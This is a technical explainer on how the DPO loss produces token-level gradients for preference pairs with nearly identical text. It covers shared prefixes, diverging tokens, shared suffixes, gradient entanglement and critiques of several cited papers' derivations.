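# Preference pairs with nearly identical text and the gradients they produce

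## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and how shared text is measured

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. Developers then train it on pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. This training makes $y^+$ more probable relative to $y^-$. Human raters or another model label which response is preferred.

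A common way to do this is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss on the pairs. It remains in regular use, for example in a training stage of the open OLMo 3 models. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) drew about 209,000 pairs from that stage's data for their experiments in *GAW-PO*.

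The two responses in a preference pair often have nearly the same text. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may agree until the fourth line, or two database records may differ in one label. Part of the training signal from such a pair cancels, part of it acts on tokens unrelated to the preference, and the preferred response can itself become less likely, even though the responses differ in little besides what the preference is about. All of these effects occur at the level of single tokens.

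### From tokens to the probability of a response

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it reads the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, one per token, known as logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

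$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<k}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad z = Wh .$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $y_{<k}$ denotes the response tokens before position $k$, and $\theta$ denotes all the model's parameters. The probabilities at each position sum to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in its own context. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

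$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) .$$

If a response has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the response has a natural log-probability of about −1.05, which corresponds to a probability of 0.35. Each token adds a term that is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. The terms are unweighted, so a comma counts in the same way as the word that makes an answer wrong.

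### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model from which training starts. For a single response $y$, let $\rho_\theta(y)$ be the change in log-probability from the reference model to the model in training:

$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) .$$

The margin of a pair is the difference between the changes for its two responses,

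$$\Delta_\theta = \rho_\theta(y^+) - \rho_\theta(y^-) ,$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

The formula comes from the older problem of finding the model with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. In the solution, the reward of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, leaving $\beta\Delta_\theta$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, then gives $\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$ as the probability that a rater prefers $y^+$. Minimizing the DPO loss therefore makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, with rewards computed from the language model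 instead of a separate reward model.

Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big] .$$

A training step moves against this gradient. The bracket sets the direction of the step, towards a higher log-probability for $y^+$ and a lower one for $y^-$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants with zero gradient, so they do not appear in the bracket. They affect the update only through $\Delta_\theta$ in the factor in front.

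That factor, the sigmoid weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$, scales each pair's gradient. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so the margin $\Delta_\theta$ is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the weight is 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 20 and 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −20. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have less effect on training. A larger $\beta$ limits drift from the reference model by reducing the weight of these pairs at smaller margins. At $\beta = 0.5$, a pair with a margin of 20 has a weight below 0.0001.

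The weight is a single number for the whole pair, so it multiplies the gradient of every token in both responses by the same amount, whether or not that token is the reason one response is preferred.

### A margin leaves two likelihoods free

The loss depends on the two log-probabilities only through their difference. Take a pair to which the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −20 and −22, and suppose that training could end in any of three places:

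| | $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ | $\log \pi(y^- \mid x)$ | Margin | Loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −22 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | −18 | −30 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Both up | −8 | −20 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Both down | −25 | −37 | 10 | 0.31 |

The three outcomes have exactly the same loss, even though the preferred response became about 150 times less likely during training in the last row, and the rejected response became about seven times more likely in the row above it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this under-specification in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, and they find it in a whole family of losses built on the same difference. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) make the same point about the preferred response in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Its log-probability can fall while the loss improves, because a wider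 gap is enough to lower the loss.

The same freedom exists at the token level, because the margin is a sum over tokens and gains on some can offset losses on others. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that an update can widen the margin while lowering the probability of a correct token in $y^+$, provided that the other tokens compensate.

Whether a fall in the probability of $y^+$ is a problem depends on the pair. Yuan and colleagues concede that if both responses are sampled from a model still in training, it is not obvious that the better one should become more likely in absolute terms. It may only be the less bad of two poor answers. The fall is more clearly a problem when $y^+$ is a human demonstration or comes from a much stronger model.

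### Where near-identical pairs come from

The recipe in *Direct Preference Optimization* was to sample both responses from one model and have them labelled. Two samples from the same model are sometimes nearly alike, but on general chat prompts they tend to be only modestly closer than samples from different models. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) counted the token edits needed to turn one response into the other, using 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. Pairs sampled from one model were on average 370 edits apart for Gemma-2-9B, 427 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 526 for Mistral-7B. Pairs with one response from Gemma and one from Mistral were 542 apart, hardly more than the pairs from Mistral alone. The answers are long and differ a great deal in wording, and Huang and Goyal had also picked the best- and worst-scoring of five samples for their same-model pairs. For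 two responses from the same model to be nearly identical, the prompt also has to leave little room for variation.

Preference pairs for prompts that a model should refuse can contain similar text. Razin and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which both already had some safety training, and sampled two responses from each model to each of a set of unsafe prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. A reward model then ranked them, so one refusal became $y^+$ and the other $y^-$. In one such pair, about an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, the refusals open differently but end with the same sentence, an offer to help with something else.

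Preference pairs in mathematics also overlap because wrong solutions usually start correctly. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a rejected answer may contain valid facts, correct intermediate calculations and appropriate formatting that may also appear in the preferred answer. In some datasets, the two responses begin with exactly the same text. Step-DPO, a method from 2024, creates such pairs by finding the first incorrect step in a failed solution, keeping the correct steps before it, and contrasting a good continuation with a bad one.

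The most extreme cases are structured records. Fodeh and colleagues trained models to read a text and record its contents in JSON, a format of named fields, brackets and quotation marks that other software can parse. One task is to label messages between patients and clinicians. When a clinician writes "No worries!", the correct record codes the phrase as partnership on the provider's side. A rejected record can be identical except that it codes the phrase as partnership on the patient's side. On average, the tokens that determine whether a record is correct make up about 20% of a completion in this task and 13% in a second one, which extracts entities and relations from scientific text. Those figures count every label, quoted phrase and link, so a pair that differs in a single label differs in far fewer tokens. Completions in the second task can be as long as 3,112 tokens.

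The similarity in these records is deliberate. Fodeh and colleagues made 60% of their rejected records by substituting errors that their fine-tuned model tended to make, and based the rest on ambiguities that annotators had identified. Ordinary prose can also be edited deliberately to make similar pairs. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a procedure in which an AI revises one response to produce the other, and the paper treats high overlap as a mark of quality.

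Huang and Goyal favour small distances between responses, and score a pair by dividing the difference in reward by the distance. But in a 2024 paper on a modified DPO loss, Pal and colleagues had already named small edit distances as a cause of falling likelihood for $y^+$. Since researchers disagree about whether small distances are desirable, it helps to define distance exactly.

### Edit distance and the parts of a pair

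The usual measure is edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ tokens of $y^+$ and the first $j$ tokens of $y^-$. Then $d(i,0) = i$, $d(0,j) = j$, and

$$d(i,j) = \min\{\, d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[\,y^+_i \neq y^-_j\,] \,\} ,$$

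where the square bracket equals 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they match. Filling in the table up to the full lengths gives the answer. The unit matters when comparing papers: Huang and Goyal count tokens, while *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* reports edits to single characters.

A raw edit count is hard to interpret without the length of the responses, because one substitution barely changes a 500-token essay but completely changes a one-word answer. The normalised form therefore divides the count by length, usually that of the longer response, which gives a number between 0 (identical) and 1 (nothing in common). Jaccard similarity is a cruder alternative that ignores word order. It divides the number of distinct tokens that the responses share by the number that appear in either.

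An example from Yuan and colleagues makes the parts of an overlapping pair easy to see. They trained GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, to state whether a short message is positive or negative. For a cheerful message about an approaching birthday, one version of their data has these two responses:

- $y^+$: It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement
- $y^-$: It has a negative sentiment based on my judgement

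The paper spells the last word of $y^-$ "judgment", apparently by mistake, since it gives the pair an edit distance of 1. If each word counts as one token, each response has nine tokens. The normalised distance is 1/9, or about 0.11, and the Jaccard similarity is 8/10.

| Part | Positions | Tokens | Context in the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 1–3 | It has a | Identical |
| Diverging token | 4 | positive / negative | Identical |
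| Shared suffix | 5–9 | sentiment based on my judgement | Different |

The shared prefix is the run of identical tokens before the two responses first differ. The diverging token is the first token that differs, so the model predicts it from the same context in both responses. The shared suffix is the identical text after the difference.

The last column is the important one. The word "sentiment" appears at position 5 in both responses, but the model predicts it from a different context in each. In $y^+$ it computes the probability of "sentiment" after "It has a positive", and in $y^-$ after "It has a negative". The hidden embeddings and probability distributions therefore differ, and in general so do the gradients. The same holds for "based", "on", "my" and "judgement", because the differing word remains in their context. Fodeh and colleagues note that it also holds for the brackets and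 field names in a JSON record, even though they look like a fixed template. In the two pyramid-scheme refusals, the closing sentence even begins at a different position, because the openings have different lengths.

Edit distance does not depend on where the responses differ. If the differing word came last, all eight shared tokens would belong to the prefix, and the model would predict each of them from the same context in both responses. If it came first, all eight would belong to the suffix, and each would have a different context in the two responses. The edit distance is 1 in both cases, and the normalised distance is 1/9.

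## Which token gradients cancel and which do not

Because a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, the bracket in the DPO gradient splits into tokens as well:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_k \mid x, y^+_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{|y^-|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_k \mid x, y^-_{<k}) .$$

The gradient terms for tokens in $y^+$ have a plus sign, and those for tokens in $y^-$ have a minus sign. Two terms with opposite signs are certain to cancel when they are the same function of the parameters, which requires the same token in the same context. Within the shared text, only the prefix before the first difference meets that condition.

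The size of each term is easiest to work out in logits. Suppose the model assigns probabilities $p$ at some position, and the response has token $v$ there. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial z_u} = [\,u = v\,] - p_u ,$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if $u$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 if not. The gradient is therefore the vector $e_v - p$, where $e_v$ has a 1 in the entry for $v$ and zeros elsewhere. If the token has a probability of 0.9, a step along this vector raises its own logit by 0.1 and lowers the other logits by 0.1 in total. A token of $y^-$ produces the same kind of vector with the sign reversed.

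In training, the learning rate, $\beta$ and the sigmoid weight all scale the step. The calculations below set their product to 1 and call the result a unit step. They are first-order, so they multiply the slope at the current point by the step and ignore curvature. Real steps are much smaller, but this shrinks every change by the same factor, so the signs and ratios stay the same.

### The shared prefix cancels exactly

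At each position in the shared prefix, the token $v$ and the probabilities $p$ are the same for both responses, so the contributions are

$$(e_v - p) - (e_v - p) = 0 .$$

The two terms are the same function of $\theta$, so their gradients are equal with respect to every parameter in the network, as well as the logits. They cancel at any prefix length and at any point in training. In the sentiment pair, the words "It has a" contribute nothing to the update.

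The prefix also cancels in the loss. Its log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model appear in both $\rho_\theta(y^+)$ and $\rho_\theta(y^-)$, so the margin $\Delta_\theta$ and the sigmoid weight are the same whether or not the prefix terms are included.

In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models on reasoning paths from a search tree, where a correct and an incorrect path often begin with the same steps. They set the log-probabilities of this common prefix to zero before computing the loss, so that its tokens would not contribute to the gradient. In exact arithmetic, this changes neither the DPO loss nor the loss of conservative DPO, the variant they used. Conservative DPO allows for some wrong preference labels but still depends on the two responses only through the margin.

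When Yin and colleagues added the mask, accuracy rose from 8.6% to 12.6% on Blocksworld, a planning benchmark, and from 48.6% to 51.0% on the MATH benchmark, but fell from 10.0% to 8.0% on the AIME competition problems. The run already included an SFT term, which raises the likelihood of $y^+$ alone, so its gradient on the shared prefix does not cancel. If the mask also covered that term, it removed a real training signal from the prefix; otherwise, the differences probably come from variation between runs. Neither explanation supports the idea that shared prefixes distort the DPO gradient.

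The gradients from the shared prefix cancel exactly only if the model computes the same thing for the prefix both times and the loss gives the prefix tokens equal weight in both responses. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can make the two computations differ, so that the gradients cancel only approximately. SimPO, a variant of DPO, can make the weights unequal because it divides each response's log-probability by the response's length. If $y^+$ has 250 tokens and $y^-$ has 200, every prefix token has a net weight of $1/250 - 1/200 = -0.001$, so training slightly lowers the probability of the shared prefix. If the lengths are swapped, training slightly raises that probability.

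A prefix token that contributes nothing to the update can still change in probability. All positions use the same matrix $W$, so an update that raises the row for "positive" and lowers the row for "negative" also changes those words' probabilities at earlier positions. Through the softmax, this changes the probability of the word that appears there. Yuan and colleagues show that these side effects can add up over a long prefix until the probabilities of both responses rise or fall together, even if the responses differ only in their last token. Fodeh and colleagues point out that if the model gives a correct token low probability before the first difference, DPO provides no direct signal to raise it.

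### The diverging token receives +1 and −1

At the first difference, call the preferred token $a$ and the rejected token $b$. Both responses still use the same probabilities $p$, so the probabilities cancel and the tokens remain:

$$(e_a - p) - (e_b - p) = e_a - e_b .$$

A unit step adds 1 to the logit of the preferred token, subtracts 1 from the logit of the rejected token, and leaves every other logit alone. This is true however likely the two tokens were beforehand. The effect on log-probabilities does depend on the starting point, because the softmax has to keep the total at one:

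$$\Delta \log p_a = 1 - p_a + p_b , \qquad \Delta \log p_b = -(1 + p_a - p_b) .$$

Suppose the model gives the preferred token a probability of $p_a = 0.5$ and the rejected token $p_b = 0.3$. The preferred token's log-probability rises by $1 - 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$, and the rejected token's falls by 1.2. The log-probability of every other token changes by $p_b - p_a = -0.2$, although its logit stays the same.

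The gain for the preferred token is never negative, but it can be very small. If the model already gives that token a probability of 0.99 and the rejected token has the remaining 0.01, the gain is only 0.02. Small losses elsewhere in the response can then outweigh it.

If the responses differ in several consecutive tokens, only the first pair of differing tokens follows this rule. The two tokens in the next pair have different contexts, so the probabilities no longer cancel.

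### The shared suffix leaves a difference between two distributions

Let $s$ be a token in the shared suffix, $p^+$ the model's distribution in the context from $y^+$, and $p^-$ its distribution in the context from $y^-$. The token's gradient contributions are $e_s - p^+$ and $-(e_s - p^-)$, and each acts on the logits for its own context.

What happens next depends on how closely the two sets of logits are tied together. The simplest assumption is that they are the same: any change made through one context applies in full to the other. The two contributions can then be added directly,

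$$(e_s - p^+) - (e_s - p^-) = p^- - p^+ ,$$

so the update is the rejected context's distribution minus the preferred context's. This time the token cancels and the probabilities remain. If the preferred context makes $s$ more likely than the rejected context does, the entry for $s$ is negative, and the update lowers the logit of a token that the preferred response contains.

The two distributions can differ widely. Suppose a question about the capital of France has the responses "Paris, on the Seine" and "Lyon, on the Seine". The word "Seine" is much more likely after "Paris" than after "Lyon". DPO pushes the word's logit up in $y^+$ and down in $y^-$, but the upward push is smaller because the word is already likely in $y^+$. If the two contexts share their logits, the word therefore becomes less likely even after "Paris".

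The change in the log-probability of $s$ in the preferred response is the product of its own gradient and the update:

$$\Delta \log p^+_s = (e_s - p^+)\cdot(p^- - p^+) = (p^-_s - p^+_s) - \sum_j p^+_j\,(p^-_j - p^+_j) .$$

### A worked example

Consider a pair that differs in one token and has $n$ shared tokens after it. At the diverging token, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the preferred token and 0.3 to the rejected one, as before. For simplicity, suppose the vocabulary in the suffix has only two tokens, and the model predicts each shared token with a probability of 0.9 after $y^+$ and 0.6 after $y^-$.

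The update at each suffix position is $(0.6, 0.4) - (0.9, 0.1) = (-0.3, 0.3)$. The gradient of the shared token in the preferred response is $(1, 0) - (0.9, 0.1) = (0.1, -0.1)$. The dot product of the two is $-0.03 - 0.03 = -0.06$, which is the change in the token's log-probability. In the rejected response, the token's gradient is $(0.4, -0.4)$, and the same update changes its log-probability by $-0.24$.

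If each position has its own logits and the prefix therefore stays where it is, the totals are:

| Suffix tokens | Change in $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ | Change in $\log \pi(y^- \mid x)$ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | −1.20 | +2.00 |
| 5 | +0.50 | −2.40 | +2.90 |
| 13 | +0.02 | −4.32 | +4.34 |
| 14 | −0.04 | −4.56 | +4.52 |
| 50 | −2.20 | −13.20 | +11.00 |

The diverging token gains 0.8 regardless of suffix length, while each suffix token in the preferred response loses 0.06, so the preferred response as a whole becomes less likely once the suffix reaches 14 tokens. The margin grows at every suffix length, and it grows faster with a longer suffix because each suffix token falls four times as much in the rejected response as in the preferred one.

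The fall depends on how probable each suffix token is in the two contexts, as well as on the length of the suffix. For a two-token vocabulary, the change per suffix token is $-2(1 - p^+_s)(p^+_s - p^-_s)$, which is close to zero when the token is nearly certain in both contexts. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 in place of 0.9 and 0.6, the fall per suffix token is only 0.0002, and it would take more than 4,000 such tokens to cancel the gain at the diverging token. A closing bracket that is obvious in both contexts therefore contributes much less to the fall than a word that fits only one of them.

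### Theorem 3 of Yuan and colleagues

Yuan and colleagues combine the three cases in one theorem. They consider two responses of the same length that differ in a single token at position $m$, with at least one shared token after it. The trainable variables are the logits at each position. For the suffix, they assume, following Pal and colleagues (2024), that the shared token is at least as probable in the preferred context as in the rejected one ($p^+_s \geq p^-_s$), and that every other token is at most as probable ($p^+_j \leq p^-_j$ for all $j \neq s$).

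Under these conditions, one DPO step has the following first-order effect on the tokens of $y^+$:

- Before position $m$, their log-probabilities do not change.
- At position $m$, the log-probability changes by $1 - s[j] + s[k]$, which is never negative. In this formula $s$ is the model's distribution at that position, $j$ is the preferred token and $k$ is the rejected one.
- After position $m$, each log-probability changes by the suffix expression derived above, which is zero or negative under the assumption. The longer the suffix, the more the preferred response as a whole tends to fall.

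The correct formula for position $m$ is $1 + s[k] - s[j]$, which is derived in the paper's appendix and agrees with the softmax derivation. Equation 13 in the main text swaps the two probabilities and gives $1 + s[j] - s[k]$.

The error in the printed formula does not change the theorem's conclusion about the sign, since neither the printed nor the correct expression can be negative, but it does change the amounts. In the worked example, the printed formula would give 1.2, which is instead the size of the rejected token's fall, and the preferred response would not start to fall until the suffix had 21 tokens. The printed formula also implies that the preferred token gains more as it becomes more likely, but its gain actually shrinks towards zero.

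### What the suffix result depends on

Both parts of the assumption about probabilities are necessary. Suppose first that the shared token has probability 0.95 in the rejected context and 0.9 in the chosen one. The update is now $(0.05, -0.05)$, which raises the token's log-probability by 0.01 in $y^+$ and by 0.005 in $y^-$. The token could easily be more probable in the rejected context if an editor corrects one word in a model's own wrong answer, because the model wrote the rest of the sentence to follow the wrong word.

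The condition on the other tokens matters when the vocabulary is larger. Suppose the preferred context splits its probability evenly between the shared word and a synonym, while the rejected context gives 0.45 to the shared word, nothing to the synonym and 0.55 to a third word. The preferred context still predicts the shared word slightly better, but the formula gives an increase of 0.225. The update lowers the synonym's logit by 0.5, which raises the shared word's probability more than the 0.05 drop in its own logit reduces it.

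The theorem also relies on an unlisted premise that the two contexts share their logits. The appendix first gives $y^+$ and $y^-$ separate logits after position $m$, but then subtracts one gradient from the other as if they belonged to the same logits and applies the result to the preferred response. If the contexts shared no parameters, there would be nothing to subtract, and each suffix token in $y^+$ would follow its own gradient. Its log-probability would rise, by $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ in the worked example, and the preferred response would become more likely at every suffix length.

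A real model lies somewhere between these extremes. It uses the same weights in both contexts, but they act on different hidden embeddings. Suppose that only the final matrix $W$ is trainable, that the two embeddings have length 1, and that $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Leaving aside the influence of other positions, each suffix token in the worked example then changes by

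$$0.02 - 0.08\,\kappa .$$

This is −0.06 at $\kappa = 1$ and +0.02 at $\kappa = 0$, the two cases already calculated. The preferred token loses probability whenever $\kappa$ is above 0.25, so the suffix can do harm even when the contexts are far from interchangeable, at least when their predictions differ this much.

Yuan and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with GPT-2 small on their sentiment data. After an SFT stage, they ran DPO on three versions of the data that differed in how much text the paired responses shared. The responses were "Positive" and "Negative" alone, with "sentiment" added, or with "sentiment based on my judgement" added. The preferred response's probability rose only in the version with no suffix, and it fell more with the long suffix than with the short one.

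The measured gradients also suggest that the contexts have much in common. Without a suffix, the cosine between the two responses' gradients soon became negative. With a suffix it was positive, and it was higher for the longer suffix. Neither suffix version has a shared prefix, so identical opening words cannot explain the positive values.

The experiment supports the direction of the effect better than it supports the formula. A single extra word turned a rise into a fall, whereas the worked example needs 14. When Yuan and colleagues used their measured gradients in the first-order calculation for the whole response, it did not predict a fall for either suffix version. They suggest the first-order approximation may be too loose.

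### Real logits are not free to move separately

The rule for the diverging token also implicitly assumes that training can raise one logit and lower another without changing the rest. This is accurate when only $W$ is trained. A training step then adds a multiple of the hidden embedding $h$ to the preferred token's row of $W$ and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's row. The two logits move by equal and opposite amounts, and the other logits at that position do not change.

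In ordinary training the hidden embedding $h$ changes as well. Since $z = Wh$, the direction that widens the gap between the two logits is $W_a - W_b$, the difference between the tokens' rows in $W$. Moving $h$ in that direction changes the logit of every token $v$ in proportion to $W_v \cdot (W_a - W_b)$, so a third token's logit can rise more than the preferred token's.

A small example has three tokens with rows $W_a = (1, 1)$, $W_b = (1, 0)$ and $W_c = (0, 3)$, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Token $a$ is preferred over token $b$. Moving the hidden state by $W_a - W_b = (0, 1)$ changes the logits by 1, 0 and 3, with a probability-weighted average of 1.1. To first order, the log-probability of $a$ therefore falls by 0.1, even though its logit rises by 1 and its margin over $b$ widens by 1.

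Razin and colleagues found such falls in trained models whose responses had no suffix. Their prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement and called for a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". After an SFT stage, they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time. The probability of the preferred token fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at some point in training. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the average probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03.

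A shared suffix is therefore one cause of a fall in the preferred response's probability, but the probability can also fall in pairs without a shared suffix. In the simplest case, a pair of single tokens, the preferred token's probability rose in GPT-2 small but fell in these larger models. The formula $1 - p_a + p_b$ gives the direct effect on the two logits, which movement of the hidden embedding can reverse.

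### Dilution begins at the first difference

Fodeh and colleagues use the term gradient dilution for updates that go to tokens unrelated to the preference, such as the brackets and field names in a JSON record. By the same derivation, the shared prefix contributes exactly zero to the gradient under DPO, so any dilution must come from tokens after the first difference.

In the worked example, the diverging token adds 2.00 to the margin and each suffix token adds 0.18. With 12 or more suffix tokens, the shared text accounts for over half of the increase, and with 50, it accounts for 9 of the 11 units. Most of the apparent progress on the preference then comes from making the same words less likely in one context than in another.

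Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*. They argue that when two answers differ in one detail, the gradient of the pair concentrates on the edited tokens. They made such pairs from answers about technical regulations, changing details such as a pressure limit of 70.0 or 75.0 megapascals. Their proof starts from the exact cancellation of the gradients on the shared prefix, then assumes that the two gradients differ by at most $\epsilon$ at each shared position after the edit and by at least $\delta$ at each edited position.

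The proposition guarantees concentration when the number of shared tokens times $\epsilon$ is less than $\delta$ times the square root of the number of edited tokens. In the worked example, the logit update has length 1.41 at the diverging token and 0.42 at each suffix token, so the guarantee covers at most three suffix tokens. Liu and colleagues justify the bound by arguing that a transformer's output changes smoothly with its input, but that only ensures that some $\epsilon$ exists, not that it is small.

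The proposition has another gap when an edit covers several tokens. The triangle inequality is cited to show that the combined gradient of the edited tokens has a length of at least $\delta$ times the square root of their number, but it gives no such lower bound, because two gradients of equal length that point in opposite directions add up to zero. The problem does not arise when the edit covers a single token.

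They also measured gradients on 500 training samples. Gradients at the edited positions were on average 3.8 times as large as those elsewhere, compared with 1.12 times for ordinary pairs. This is an average per token, and a long answer has many more shared tokens than edited ones. It would take four shared tokens to outweigh one edited token if their gradients all pointed the same way, or 15 if they were all at right angles to each other. The paper is also unclear about what the ratio measures. It describes the ratio as the size of the gradient of a single response's tokens, but writes it with the symbol for the difference between the two responses, and only the difference would show how much of the gradient remains after cancellation.

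Counting tokens can exaggerate dilution too. Fodeh and colleagues base part of their argument on the small share of tokens that decide whether a record is correct. But Dutulescu and colleagues note that the absolute values in a token's logit gradient add up to $2(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the model predicts a bracket with a probability of 0.999 in both contexts, the two contributions add up to at most 0.004, compared with 2 at the diverging token. A template token takes up a significant part of the update only if its probability is well below 1 in at least one context.

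The order of the fields in a record affects its gradient. If the disputed label comes last, the gradients from almost all the template tokens cancel. If it comes first, each later bracket and field name adds to the gradient by an amount that depends on how much the wrong label changes the model's predictions.

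## When the likelihoods of both responses move together

Adding up the effects on single tokens gives the change in a whole response. A shorter route treats each response's log-probability as one function of the parameters, with one gradient, and needs no assumption about where the two responses differ. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ and $g^-$ the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. A DPO step on the pair changes the parameters by

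$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g^+ - g^-), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta) ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, a log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this step:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\big) ,$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big) .$$

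The inner product $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. It appears in both formulas, so the change in each response's likelihood depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence "gradient entanglement". If the inner product were zero, every step would make $y^+$ more likely and $y^-$ less likely.

### Three possible outcomes

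The margin changes by the difference between the two formulas:

$$C\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - 2\langle g^+, g^- \rangle + \|g^-\|^2\big) = C\,\|g^+ - g^-\|^2 .$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so to first order the margin never shrinks. This rules out a step that lowers $y^+$ and raises $y^-$, and leaves three outcomes. The table gives an example of each, with $C = 1$:

| Outcome | $\|g^+\|^2$ | $\|g^-\|^2$ | Inner product | Change in $y^+$ | Change in $y^-$ | Change in margin |
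|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| Both fall | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Both rise | 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

In the middle row, the inner product of 5 is larger than the preferred response's squared norm of 4, so $y^+$ changes by $4 - 5 = -1$. The inner product is smaller than the rejected response's squared norm of 9, so $y^-$ changes by $5 - 9 = -4$. The margin still grows by 3, so the loss decreases. In the last row, the norms are swapped. Both responses become more likely, and the margin again grows by 3.

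The outcome is ideal when the inner product is smaller than both squared norms. Equivalently, the cosine of the angle between the gradients must be smaller than the ratio of the shorter gradient's length to the longer one's. In the middle row the lengths are 2 and 3, so the limit is 0.67, and the cosine of 0.83 exceeds it. Two gradients of equal length always satisfy the condition, however similar they are. If the condition fails, both likelihoods fall when $y^-$ has the longer gradient and rise when the other response does.

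Yuan and colleagues often found that the gradient had a larger norm for the rejected response than for the chosen one. This is plausible because a token's logit gradient grows as the token becomes less likely, and training lowers the probability of $y^-$ relative to $y^+$.

Both likelihoods can fall even when the gradients are not nearly parallel. In the earlier token-level example with 14 suffix tokens, if a single other token has all the remaining probability at the diverging position, the squared gradient norms are 0.66 for the preferred response and 5.26 for the dispreferred one. Their inner product is 0.70, so the cosine is only 0.38. The change for the preferred response is 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04, as before.

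### Losses that weight the responses differently

DPO gives the two gradients equal weight, but many related losses do not. Their steps have the form $\eta\,(d_w g^+ - d_l g^-)$, where the letters $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser. The weight $d_w$ is the rate at which the loss falls as $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ rises, and $d_l$ is the rate at which it falls as $\log \pi(y^- \mid x)$ falls. The same first-order argument gives

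$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(d_w\|g^+\|^2 - d_l\langle g^+, g^- \rangle\big) ,$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(d_w\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - d_l\|g^-\|^2\big) .$$

The preferred response therefore becomes more likely when the inner product is below $(d_w/d_l)\,\|g^+\|^2$, and the rejected response becomes less likely when the inner product is below $(d_l/d_w)\,\|g^-\|^2$. A higher $d_w/d_l$ makes the first condition easier to satisfy and the second harder.

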